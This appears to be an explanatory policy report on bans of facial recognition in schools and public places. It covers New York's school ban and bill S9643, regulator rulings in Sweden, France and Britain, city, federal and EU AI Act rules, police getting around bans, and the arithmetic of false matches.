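The Security Industry Association, a trade body, drew support from the same survey. In *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023), it points out that 22 per cent of districts planned to use facial recognition and another 54 per cent were open to it. These figures are compatible with the sceptical majority if they describe only districts, and a district can be open to a technology without thinking it worth the risk. Only seven of 212 district data protection officers reported using facial recognition, five of them only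 to record staff attendance.

### The commissioner's order

New York State's education commissioner, Betty Rosa, banned facial recognition in schools on 27 September 2023. Her order forbids schools to buy or use it unless a commissioner issues a new order. The ban also covers applying for a grant to buy it, which Lockport had done. Districts that had already bought systems with bond act money had to stop using them and certify that they had stopped.

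Rosa gave two main reasons for the ban: studies had reported higher rates of false matches for some groups, and schools could use the technology without parents' consent. She wrote that the claimed benefits did not outweigh these concerns "at this time" because there was little information about real cases in which facial recognition had helped prevent violence. Her reasoning would allow a different decision if better evidence appeared.

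Unlike the report, the commissioner's order made no exception for pupils who unlock a device with their faces. The Security Industry Association correctly complained that the report had not recommended a ban, but the legislature had left the decision to her.

Rosa let districts decide whether to use other biometrics, such as fingerprints, after considering privacy, civil rights, the tool's effectiveness and parents' views. More than 40 districts had used some form of biometrics before the moratorium, for purposes such as lunch accounts and school buses.

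### How bill S9643 would change the law

A later commissioner could undo Rosa's ban by signing another order. S9643, which four Democratic senators introduced on 31 March 2026, would remove that power. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026), would mainly delete parts of the existing law: the moratorium's end date, the commissioner's authority to lift it and the passage about the report. Only the legislature could then repeal the prohibition.

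The bill would bind public, private and charter schools up to the end of secondary education, but not universities, police forces or vendors. Schools could neither buy nor use "biometric identifying technology". The existing statute, the New York State Senate's *Use of biometric identifying technology in schools*, defines this as any automated or semi-automated tool that helps verify a person's identity from bodily or behavioural characteristics, including faces, fingerprints, voices and gait.

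That definition depends on identity, so it probably leaves out emotion recognition, although the state's report had mentioned the use of emotion recognition on pupils. It is less clear whether the definition covers software that tracks people by their general appearance. Motorola Solutions claimed to have orders from four New York districts for a product that uses "appearance signatures", and its executives told state officials that the feature might break the law, according to Biometric Update. S9643 keeps the old definition, although lawmakers could have settled both questions by also naming tracking and emotion recognition.

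The bill's exceptions differ from those in the two earlier rules:

| Use in a school | Moratorium, 2020 | Rosa's order, 2023 | S9643 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for barred visitors by face | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Pupil unlocks a school tablet by face | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Pupil unlocks a school tablet by fingerprint | Banned | District decides | Allowed |
| Pupil pays for lunch by fingerprint | Banned | District decides | Banned |
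| Staff clock in by face, with written consent | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fingerprint check on a job applicant | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Apart from making the ban permanent, S9643 would change the rules for fingerprints more than those for faces. The NYCLU's *Biometrics in Schools Ban* says that the bill would "codify and expand upon" the commissioner's rules. It would prevent New York schools from offering fingerprint payments for lunch. Amelia Vance, the student privacy lawyer who had doubts about the proposed federal funding ban, told Prothero (2023), in *Does Facial Recognition Technology Make Schools Safer?*, that such payments had shortened lunch queues and spared children from having to say that they received free meals.

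The text contains no penalty and does not give parents a right to sue. The Education Department, which Lockport parents sued for being too lenient, would presumably enforce it.

The Senate passed S9643 by 38 votes to 22 on 1 June 2026 and sent it to the Assembly's Education Committee the same day. It was still there at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *NY S09643* (2026), and in November the Ban the Scan coalition still listed it among the bills it wanted passed. The same committee was also slow with an earlier version of the permanent ban. Monica Wallace, who wrote the original moratorium bill, introduced that version in January 2024, according to the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2024). The current Assembly version dates from March 2025. The legislature's two-year session ends with 2026, so if the Assembly does not act by then, the sponsors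 will have to start again.

### Whether facial recognition makes schools safer

Lockport bought its cameras after a series of mass shootings in American schools, but a watchlist is poorly suited to preventing them. The state's report cited research by the Violence Project, a non-profit group, which found that 70 per cent of school shooters from 1980 to 2019 were current students. Lockport's policy kept students off the list, so its system would not have flagged a shooter who was a current student. A district could list students too, but staff would first have to know which ones were dangerous.

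The project's founders, Densley and Peterson, have since examined 35 incidents between 2000 and 2025 in which someone set out to kill people in a school (*Trends and Recommendations*, 2026). In 28 of them, or 80 per cent, the attacker was a current or former student. This figure includes former students, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 70 per cent. Facial recognition probably has the best chance of catching attackers who are former students, because a school that has expelled someone has a photograph of them and a reason to put them on a watchlist. Densley and Peterson do not count former students separately.

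Even a correct alert might come too late. Most of the attacks lasted only minutes, and several began outdoors and moved inside within seconds. Densley and Peterson did not test facial recognition, but they think physical security in general delays attackers rather than preventing attacks. They put more hope in earlier warnings. In 19 of the 35 cases the attackers had revealed their plans, and in 25 they had shown visible signs of crisis. Staff who learn of such a threat could add a name to a watchlist, but they could also get help for the student or call the police immediately.

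Outsiders commit a larger share of the other killings at schools. Densley and Peterson counted 363 such incidents, which mostly resembled ordinary community violence. Only a quarter of the perpetrators were current or former students, and 34 per cent had no known connection to the school. But a school is unlikely to have a stranger's face on its watchlist. Nearly 80 per cent of these incidents also took place outside the building, where a camera at the entrance might not capture them, and a similar share took place outside class time.

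The industry says schools want facial recognition to screen visitors. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association told Foss that schools were not trying to monitor students. He also said the state had relied on outdated research and that higher error rates for some groups were "mostly a solved problem". If he is right about accuracy, one of Rosa's reasons for the ban is weaker, but even a perfectly accurate system cannot flag a shooter who is not on the list.

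The Security Industry Association says that in the few months before the pandemic, Lockport's system flagged several people who had entered school grounds despite legal restrictions, including sex offenders. This is plausible, because the district had bought the system to find such people. But the association does not say exactly how many people the system flagged, how many false alerts staff had to deal with, or whether a receptionist checking identity documents would have caught the same people. Vice asked the district and the police whether the system had ever prevented an incident and got no answer.

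A school also has to pay for such a system and find people to run it. Kenneth Trump, a school security consultant, told Prothero that districts often buy equipment with one-off grants and then fail to budget for training and upkeep. He said that staff discover most plots by talking with students, and he thought it a mistake to take time from that to manage cameras. Vance broadly supported New York's ban but warned that a worthwhile use might yet appear and that a ban could be hard to reverse.

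Visitor screening is the most credible safety use of facial recognition in schools, but no one has measured its benefits. The Security Industry Association proposed that New York let schools use the technology for security, and for student services only with parental consent. Schools in Europe had already tried relying on consent.

### Sweden: a roll call by camera

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organisations from processing biometric data to identify someone. The exceptions include explicit consent and an important public interest set out in law. Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. Even with a legal basis, an organisation may not collect more data than its purpose requires, or use personal data if it could reasonably achieve the purpose in another way.

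At a high school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, a camera filmed 22 students for three weeks as they entered a classroom, and software matched their faces with stored photographs to record attendance. Parents gave explicit consent, students could opt out, and the data stayed on a computer with no internet connection in a locked cupboard. The municipal school board estimated that calling the roll took ten minutes a lesson and that cameras would save the school 17,280 hours a year.

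The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection, then called Datainspektionen, nevertheless fined the board 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) in August 2019. This was its first fine under the GDPR, according to its *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019). Its full reasoning is in *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019).

The authority rejected the parents' consent because students depend on their school for grades, student aid and chances of further study or work, so they can't freely refuse. Under the decision, consent might still be a suitable basis for other school activities, such as class photographs, which matter little to a student's future. Attendance is different because the law requires it and students can't opt out of the school's checks.

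The board also argued that it needed the cameras to carry out its legal duties. The authority accepted that recording attendance was a task in the public interest, but found no law that expressly allowed schools to use biometric data for it. Schools could also take attendance in less intrusive ways, so the cameras were disproportionate even for 22 students over three weeks. The board had failed to assess the risks properly or consult the authority first, and the GDPR makes no exception for pilot projects.

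Because the board hoped to continue using facial recognition, the authority warned it that this would probably break the law again. The Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm upheld the fine in 2021 and agreed that the consent was not voluntary, as MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021) reports. The school therefore could not have resumed the facial recognition roll call by improving its consent forms. It could go back to taking attendance by hand, but to use facial recognition it would have needed a law that expressly permitted it and a convincing reason why simpler methods were inadequate.

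### France: gates that never opened

In December 2018 the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur approved a trial of facial recognition gates at two high schools, Les Eucalyptus in Nice and Ampère in Marseille, with the technology company Cisco. The system was meant to admit students by face and track visitors' movements. Two civil liberties groups and a parents' federation went to court. While their case was pending, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, announced that the gates were neither necessary nor proportionate, as AFP's *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée des lycées* (2019) reports.

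The mayor of Nice, Christian Estrosi, responded by calling the CNIL "a State within the State", according to *First Ever Decision of a French Court Applying GDPR to Facial Recognition*. The trial did not go ahead, and the region told the court that parts of the case had lost their purpose as a result. The judges disagreed and ruled on the system anyway, because the council had never withdrawn its decision. In New York, by contrast, the Albany judge had dismissed the Lockport suit once a new law gave the parents what they wanted.

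In *La Quadrature du Net et autres* (27 February 2020), the Tribunal administratif de Marseille annulled the decision to launch the trial. It held that the region had exceeded its powers, because head teachers are responsible for supervising pupils. The region had planned to obtain consent through a form signed by students, or by their parents if they were minors, but the court held that a signature was not enough to ensure free and informed consent from people under the school's authority. The court also found that the region had not shown that badges, with video surveillance if necessary, would be inadequate for controlling the entrance.

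In principle, the ruling left more room than the Swedish decision, because the judges objected to the lack of safeguards around the consent form rather than ruling out consent altogether. A head teacher might try again with stronger safeguards and evidence that badges had failed, but most schools would find that failure hard to show, and the CNIL's objection would still apply. Badge checks remained lawful.

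### Britain: paying for lunch

British regulators have been more willing to let schools continue using facial recognition. In October 2021 nine schools in North Ayrshire, Scotland, began using it in their canteens. A pupil looked into a camera at the till, and the system matched the face with a registered photograph and charged the pupil's account, according to Biometric Update. The system affected 2,569 pupils, according to *Facial recognition technology in schools*, published by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces Britain's own version of the GDPR. The council stopped using the system soon after people raised concerns with the ICO.

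The council claimed that 97 per cent of parents had consented, but the ICO told it in January 2023 that the system had probably broken the law. UKAuthority reports that the council could not show that it had obtained explicit consent and had not given people a genuine choice. The council had also explained too little about how long it would keep the data.

Unlike the Swedish authority, the ICO did not think a school's power over its pupils ruled out consent. According to the law firm Morton Fraser MacRoberts (2023), it considered consent the right legal basis for canteen payments and recommended changes that would make the system lawful. The two regulators differed partly because a pupil can pay for lunch by card but cannot opt out of having attendance recorded. The regulators also asked different questions. Privacy International's *ICO warns North Ayrshire Council for adopting facial recognition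 in schools* notes that critics were disappointed that the ICO had not considered whether identifying children by face was a proportionate way to sell them lunch. The Swedish and French cases would have failed that proportionality test even with valid consent.

The ICO took the same approach in July 2024, when it reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Chelmsford, Essex, for using facial recognition in its canteen. The school had neither assessed the risks to pupils' data beforehand nor asked pupils to opt in, according to Privacy International's *UK ICO reprimands schools over facial recognition*. The ICO made five recommendations for complying with the law. A British school may therefore be able to use facial recognition lawfully at the till if it assesses the risks first, asks for explicit consent and gives pupils another way to pay.

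## Bans on use in public places: how they are written and what they leave open

A ban on facial recognition in public places has to address more questions than a ban in schools, because police, shopkeepers and federal agents can all point cameras at the same street. Its drafters have to decide whom it binds, which act it forbids, where it applies, what exceptions it allows and what happens to someone who breaks it. Laws and bills called bans differ on all of these points.

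In 2019 San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition, in Chapter 19B of its administrative code (City and County of San Francisco, 2019), which the city has since amended several times. Portland, Oregon, banned the technology in both city government and private businesses, and the City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* contains the rules for businesses. The U.S. Senate's *ICE Out of Our Faces Act*, a bill from February 2026, would stop Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) from using it. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act restricts live identification by the police.

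| | San Francisco | Portland, businesses | ICE Out of Our Faces Act (bill) | AI Act, live police use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | City departments | Private firms and individuals | ICE and CBP officers, their contractors and deputised local police | Police and anyone acting for them |
| Forbidden act | Obtaining, keeping or using the technology or its results | Using it | Acquiring, possessing or using it, or using other bodies' results | Using it live |
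| Where | Anywhere except federally regulated parts of the airport and port | Places open to the public | Within the United States | Publicly accessible spaces |
| Main exceptions | Unsolicited results; built-in features that nobody uses | Legal duties; unlocking a device; face detection on social media | None | Some victims and missing people; serious threats; suspects in listed crimes |
| Remedy | Court order, after 30 days' notice | Damages or $1,000 a day | Damages, exclusion of evidence, discipline of officers | Fines, if the country lets regulators fine public bodies |

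### Whom a ban binds

San Francisco's ban covers the police and every other city department, but not shops, landlords or federal agents. The district attorney and the sheriff can also exempt themselves by certifying in writing that a particular technology is necessary for an investigation or prosecution and explaining how the rules would obstruct that work. If giving that explanation would itself obstruct the work, they need only declare that it would. The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, may then hold a hearing and ask the official to attend, but the exemption doesn't require its approval.

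Portland's council unanimously passed two ordinances on facial recognition in September 2020. According to the City of Portland, the first, which covers only the city's own bureaus, took effect immediately, and the second, which covers private entities, took effect on 1 January 2021. The second ordinance excludes all federal, state and county bodies from its definition of a private entity. A county sheriff can therefore use facial recognition in Portland without breaking either ordinance, and apparently a public school district can too.

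The Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns to limit federal power, objected that the ban on business use interfered with property rights. It would have preferred a ban on sharing data between private systems and government. That would address the risk of police using data from a shop's cameras, but it would not have helped the lawyers whom Madison Square Garden turned away, because the Garden used its own system for its own purposes.

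The ICE bill is narrower than its official description, "to limit the Department of Homeland Security's use of facial recognition". It wouldn't affect airport security screeners, who work for the same department. It would also cover local police officers whom the federal government has deputised to enforce immigration law. Without that clause, ICE could leave the scanning to them.

### Which act a ban forbids

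A police force banned from using facial recognition can still ask another force to run a search, unless the ban also covers the results. San Francisco's ban covers them by prohibiting its departments from obtaining, keeping, accessing or using information from facial recognition. Departments do not break the law if another agency sends them a result they did not ask for, but they must record that they received it.

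The wording probably bars city departments from requesting facial recognition results from another police force, because the city would have had little need for an exception for unsolicited results if departments were free to request them. But it refers to facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", so a police lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover a result from another force's software.

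Portland's bureaus may not "acquire, evaluate or use" facial recognition, or direct anyone outside the city government to use it on their behalf, according to the Tenth Amendment Center. It is unclear whether this covers a detective who informally asks a colleague in the next county to run a search. The ICE bill avoids this ambiguity by forbidding officers to use information from a system "operated by another entity", whether or not they asked for it.

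Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DHS Surveillance Technology Moratorium Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in June, would suspend certain Homeland Security contracts for surveillance and data analysis until public audits are completed. A suspension is easy to check because contracts leave records, but it does less to restrain an agency that already owns its software.

What a ban forbids also depends on how it defines facial recognition. San Francisco's definition covers both identification and verification. Portland's ordinance on businesses defines face recognition as a one-to-many search, so it clearly covers a shop that compares its customers with a watchlist, but probably not a gym that checks each member against one stored photograph. Yet the ordinance also exempts people who unlock their own phones, which would be unnecessary if verification were already lawful. The ICE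 bill has the widest definition, covering voice, gait and software that infers someone's emotions, associations or location from their face or body. Ordinary fingerprinting would remain legal under the bill.

Broad wording can also ban things that nobody meant to ban. San Francisco had to amend its law within months because the law prohibited departments from obtaining facial recognition at all, and many ordinary products now include the technology. The amendment, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019), lets a department buy such a product if the manufacturer built in the feature, the department needs the product for other reasons and no version without the feature is available. Staff still may not use the feature, so a city employee may carry a work phone that can recognise faces but must unlock it some other way. Portland, by contrast, allowed city staff to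 unlock their devices by face.

### Places and exceptions

San Francisco's ban applies to city departments wherever they work, while Portland's ban on businesses applies only in places that offer goods, lodging, amusement, transport or other services to the public. Portland's ban doesn't cover homes, genuine private clubs or other places that are "distinctly private", so an office that admits only employees may well be exempt.

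Portland's businesses may also use facial recognition to the extent that they need it to comply with federal, state or local law. A new federal security rule for airlines, for example, would widen this exception without any decision by the city. Another exception lets city bureaus protect privacy by detecting faces in a recording and blurring them before release, according to Digital Watch's *Portland city (USA) introduces restrictions on facial recognition technology*.

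Neither San Francisco's ban nor the ICE bill makes an exception for emergencies. San Francisco has separate provisions for using surveillance technology when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but the facial recognition ban has its own list of exceptions. On a strict reading, the city's police could not use facial recognition to search for a kidnapped child. The ICE bill would probably also end CBP's face checks on travellers at airports, because it makes no exception for the border.

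Politicians who want exceptions tend to cite such extreme cases. Massachusetts governor Charlie Baker insisted on exceptions before he signed a statewide restriction in late 2020. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, he argued that the riot showed why police needed to keep the technology, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021).

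### What happens when someone breaks a ban

In its original ordinance, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2019) declared that "legally enforceable safeguards" must be in place before the city deploys any surveillance technology. For facial recognition, the safeguard is that anyone affected by a violation may sue the city. They must first give written notice, and they can't sue if the city corrects the violation within 30 days. A successful plaintiff can get a court order and legal costs but no damages.

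This works reasonably well against a camera that is still running, because the city can switch it off, but badly against a single search, which is over in seconds. The person whose photograph an officer submitted may never learn of the search, and nothing the city does in the following month can undo one that has already led to an arrest.

Portland gives people a stronger reason to sue, because anyone injured by a material violation can claim their losses or $1,000 for each day it lasted, whichever is greater. A business that receives a written demand can avoid paying the other side's legal fees by offering enough money before the case starts. The ordinance does not provide for city inspections or fines, so enforcement depends on customers noticing that a shop has scanned them.

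The ICE bill would combine several remedies:

- People could sue the federal government for damages, including punitive damages, and state attorneys general could sue on their residents' behalf.
- The government could not use information obtained in breach of the ban in any investigation or proceeding, except one about the breach itself.
- Immigration officers would have 30 days from the bill's enactment to delete everything they had collected for biometric surveillance, including data from before the ban.
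- Officers who broke the rules could face retraining, suspension or dismissal.

Excluding evidence probably matters most to investigators, who gain little from a search that could damage the case. It would also give defence lawyers a reason to find out whether a search took place. But it only works if someone discloses the search. An officer who uses a match to pick a suspect and then obtains a witness statement can build a case file with no mention of facial recognition.

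### The bills in Congress

The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act would apply to the whole federal government. Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley and Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley, all Democrats, first introduced it on 25 June 2020. Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020) notes that the moratorium had no time limit; only another act of Congress could end it.

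The bill would restrict state and local police through funding conditions. Under the 2020 version, they would have had to adopt a similar ban to receive Byrne grants, a major source of federal funding for local law enforcement. A police force willing to give up the grants could have kept using facial recognition. States could also have passed their own laws on the technology.

The bill has never come close to passing. The 2021 Senate version died in the Judiciary Committee (LegiScan, *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2021*, 2021). The 2023 House version had 15 sponsors, all Democrats (LegiScan, *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023*, 2023). That year's bill included a ban on spending federal money on biometric surveillance systems (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use*,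 2023).

Markey and his colleagues reintroduced the bill on 25 September 2026, the date Targeted News Service gives for his announcement. The new version keeps the main elements. It would bar federal agencies from identifying people by face, voice, gait or other permanent physical traits, and bar courts from admitting information that an agency gathered in breach of the ban. People could sue over unlawful use of their biometric data, and so could state attorneys general. IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) reports that the sponsors now point particularly to a mobile facial recognition app used by ICE and CBP.

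The same app, Mobile Fortify, was a reason for the narrower ICE bill. In the autumn of 2025, Markey twice asked ICE to stop using it, according to *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026). Several civil liberties groups that back the general moratorium also endorsed this bill. India McKinney of the Electronic Frontier Foundation called immigration enforcement "a great place to start" and said government face surveillance would be harmful even if it were completely accurate.

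The ICE bill has not advanced either. Congress Docket's *ICE Out of Our Faces Act* (2026) records its introduction in the House on 4 February and its referral to a subcommittee on border security the next day. In September, Modern Action still listed that referral as the latest action, and the Senate version was also in committee. Both this bill and the moratorium will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

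### Live identification under the EU's AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. Remote biometric identification typically works at a distance and without people's active involvement, and the term excludes verification. Real-time use includes searches run after a short delay, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a minute. A publicly accessible space can be privately owned, like a shopping centre or a stadium, and can charge for entry.

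The Act then allows police to use live identification if it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to find a suspect in one of 16 kinds of crime, including murder, rape, armed robbery and drug trafficking, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

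These exceptions apply only in member states that pass a law permitting live identification, and each state can allow fewer uses than the Act does, or none. In a country without such a law, the police may not use live facial recognition even to look for a missing child.

Where national law does permit it, the police have to take these steps:

1. They assess how the system would affect fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. In an urgent case they may register it afterwards.
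2. They ask a court or an independent administrative authority for permission. The request must show that the search is necessary and proportionate, and limited in time, area and the people it targets.
3. In an emergency they may start without permission but must ask for it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.
4. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and may not take a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of its output alone.
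5. They notify the national market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use.

Suppose police want to find a murder suspect who they believe will travel through a city's main station. They could ask a judge for permission to search for him there on a given day, but could not leave the cameras running afterwards to look for people wanted for shoplifting. The system would still have to scan every traveller to find him. The Act therefore limits the purpose and duration of mass scanning, which Reclaim Your Face had wanted to end, but does not prevent it.

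### What Article 5 leaves out

Retrospective identification falls outside the ban because it isn't live. The Act instead classes it as high-risk, which brings requirements such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements start to apply later than the prohibitions. Police who search for a particular suspect in recorded footage will need permission from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours. They won't need it for the first identification of a possible suspect if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. That exemption covers one of the most common reasons for running a search, to name an offender whom police have only a picture of.

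In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and extended the police's power to use facial recognition to minor offences, which would include attending a banned march. Attending a march is not among the crimes for which the AI Act allows live identification. Civil liberties groups argued that the Hungarian system worked quickly enough to count as real-time, which would make its use on marchers unlawful. If the police had instead recorded the march and searched the footage a week later, Article 5's ban on live identification would not have applied, but marchers would still have risked a fine.

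The ban also does not cover private businesses unless they act for the police. A supermarket that scans shoppers for people it has barred is not carrying out law enforcement as the Act defines it, but it must still comply with the GDPR's limits on biometric data and the AI Act's high-risk rules. Some of Article 5's other prohibitions do apply to companies, including the one that forbids anyone to build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet or security cameras. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

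The ban also covers only the use of a live system. A police force may buy one, install it and switch it on when an exception applies, and a company may sell it. San Francisco's ban on obtaining the technology would prevent all of that. The European approach makes an exception workable, because police cannot realistically obtain a city-wide camera system at an hour's notice. It also leaves the equipment in place, so police could run an unlawful search simply by deciding to.

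Article 5 is stricter about emotion recognition in education, where it forbids sale for that purpose as well as use. A school may not use software that infers pupils' emotions from their faces, voices or other bodily data, except for medical or safety reasons, and parental consent doesn't make it lawful. The ban also covers workplaces but not shops or streets, so advertisers may still use screens that infer whether passers-by are happy, subject to other rules. The Act's definition of emotion recognition excludes software that detects pain or fatigue, and software that detects a smile without inferring what the person feels. A vendor that sells a measure of pupils' "engagement" could try to describe it as a physical state rather than an emotion, and regulators would then have to decide what the product infers.

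### Searches through other agencies

American cities have had bans for longer, so there is more evidence of how police respond. The Markup reported that by January 2021, police in places with bans could still get facial recognition results through state and federal agencies or private companies. Mohammad Tajsar, a civil liberties lawyer, expected police to look for loopholes in any such law and described the problem as one of policing rather than surveillance.

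Reporting for the *Washington Post*, MacMillan (2024) found from police documents that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had repeatedly asked neighbouring forces to run photographs of suspects through facial recognition. San Francisco's police had made at least five such requests since the ban. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* reports that some went to a regional intelligence centre and others to the police in nearby Daly City. None produced a match.

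Austin banned facial recognition in 2020, but its officers received the results of at least 13 searches, some of which appear to have produced matches. An officer in neighbouring Leander sent one set of photographs to a colleague in Austin, who replied, "That's him! Thank you very much," according to PetaPixel's *Police Are Getting Around Legally Banned Facial Recognition* (2024).

These numbers are small for two large cities over several years, which suggests that the bans prevented routine use, but they don't show how much the bans reduced use overall. San Francisco's police had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017, two years before the ban, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported at the time, so the city may have had little use to prevent. The figures are also minimums, because they include only requests that left a record. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney,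 believed there were others: "Police are using it but not saying they are using it."

San Francisco's legislators could at least see the five requests, because the police department had listed them in a summary for the Board of Supervisors. A police spokesman told the *Post* that the requests had violated the ordinance, but the city did not penalise the department. San Francisco had banned outside results and had a way to learn of violations, but it still lacked a consequence that would deter officers. A rule excluding such results from evidence might have deterred them, though not in these five cases, because the requests produced no matches.

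Since then the city has reduced its reporting requirements. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024), an amendment passed that December, requires departments to report on approved surveillance technology every two years after their first report, instead of every year. They also no longer have to report how often they shared its data with outside bodies or who received it. Such sharing includes a police department sending a still from a security camera to another force for a face search. Departments must still log any facial recognition results they receive without requesting them.

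A ban on buying facial recognition is much easier to enforce than a ban on receiving its results. A purchase requires a budget, a contract and usually a vote, any of which a journalist or campaigner can find. Asking another force to run a search takes only an email between two officers, who have little reason to mention it. City bans have probably done more to stop police from building their own systems than to stop occasional searches in cases that a detective badly wants to solve.

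### Repeal and partial repeal

Some legislatures have reversed their bans openly. Virginia passed a near-ban that took effect in July 2021 and stopped local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition unless the state legislature specifically authorised it. A year later, a new law replaced it with a list of permitted uses and conditions, including an accuracy standard and a prohibition on live tracking in public places. The near-ban had not been in force long enough to show its effect on crime or wrongful arrests, so its repeal is better evidence of changing political support than of whether it worked.

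New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, during a surge in murders, the city council voted to let officers request searches when investigating violent crimes but kept the ban on using the technology for general surveillance. In spring 2022, Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* had described such reversals as a trend. It described only a "shaky countertrend" in Colorado, where legislators were debating new limits on the technology's use by police and schools.

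The narrower New Orleans ban also failed to keep police from using live facial recognition. In May 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that officers had been receiving live alerts on their phones for about two years from Project NOLA, a private non-profit group with more than 200 facial recognition cameras around the city. The police superintendent had paused the alerts a month earlier. The council had allowed case-by-case searches for particular suspects, but these cameras scanned everyone who passed and alerted police when a face matched someone on a watchlist. The ordinance restricted the city, not private groups, so Project NOLA could keep its cameras running after the police stopped receiving alerts.

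San Francisco has kept its ban on facial recognition while loosening its rules on other surveillance technology. In March 2024 the city's voters approved Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance technology for a year before they submit a policy for it to the Board of Supervisors. Police may then keep using the technology unless the Board votes against it. The ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, so police can't use Proposition E to introduce facial recognition. In July 2026 the Board was preparing to consider a large bill with a provision that would further reduce oversight of surveillance technology, according to *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026).

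## How false matches arise and whom they affect

The sponsors of the federal moratorium bill said when they reintroduced it in September 2026 that facial recognition could be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black, Brown and Asian people than white men, IANS reports. Three years earlier, Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association told Foss that the newest technologies had no such differences. Test results partly support both claims, because error rates depend heavily on the algorithm, the threshold and the photographs.

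### The trade-off that the threshold sets

*FRTE Demographics*, a results page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes most false matches to real resemblance between people's faces, so they happen even with flawless photographs. Missed matches often result from poor lighting or an awkward camera angle.

Raising the threshold for a match reduces false alerts but makes the software miss more people on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, has tested several facial recognition products for the police. For its first test, in 2022, 401 actors, extras and police cadets were photographed and walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff. The laboratory has reused the pictures and footage since. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers software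 that Essex Police use. At a threshold of 45, the software recognised 94 per cent of people on the watchlist as they walked past. With 18,000 faces on the list, it would also have raised a false alert for about one in 830 other passers-by. At a threshold of 63, it raised no false alerts but recognised only 83 per cent of people on the watchlist.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that a system normally applies one threshold to everyone because it cannot adjust to the person in the picture. If strangers from one group tend to get higher similarity scores than strangers from another, the first group will have more false matches at the same threshold.

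Police also cannot copy a threshold from one product to another. Essex Police said they would treat groups equally by setting theirs "at 0.6 or above". Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from tests of NeoFace, a different company's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

### From one comparison to a year of alerts

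A live system compares each passer-by with every face on the watchlist, so even a tiny error rate can produce many false alerts. Let f be the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly reports as matches, and let N be the number of faces on the watchlist. An innocent passer-by has a chance of 1 − f of not matching any particular face on the list. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of matching none of them is (1 − f)^N. The chance of triggering at least one false match is therefore:

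1 − (1 − f)^N

When this chance is small, it is almost exactly fN. Doubling the watchlist then doubles the false alerts.

A school's facial recognition system might have a false match rate of one in ten million and a watchlist of 300 people. Each scan of someone who isn't on the list then has about a one in 33,000 chance of causing a false alert. If 1,500 people each pass ten cameras a day, the system makes 15,000 scans and produces an average of 0.45 false alerts a day, or 81 in a 180-day school year. If banned visitors come twice a year and the system always catches them, staff will receive 83 alerts, of which two are correct.

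The system is wrong so often because banned visitors are extremely rare among 2.7 million scans a year. The results change in proportion to the assumptions:

| Assumption | False alerts a year | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 81 | 2 in 83 |
| Watchlist of 3,000 instead of 300 | 810 | 2 in 812 |
| False match rate ten times lower | 8 | 2 in 10 |
| False match rate ten times higher for one person in ten | 154 | 2 in 156 |

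In the last row, 150 of the 1,500 people belong to a group with the higher rate. They account for 81 of the 154 false alerts, slightly more than the other 1,350 people combined. A member of the group can expect a false alert about once every two years, compared with about once every 19 years for anyone else.

These rates are within the range of real products. The Corsight results imply a false match rate of about one in 100 million at a threshold of 55, which would give the school about eight false alerts a year. At a threshold of 45, the implied rate is about one in 15 million, which would give the school 54 false alerts a year.

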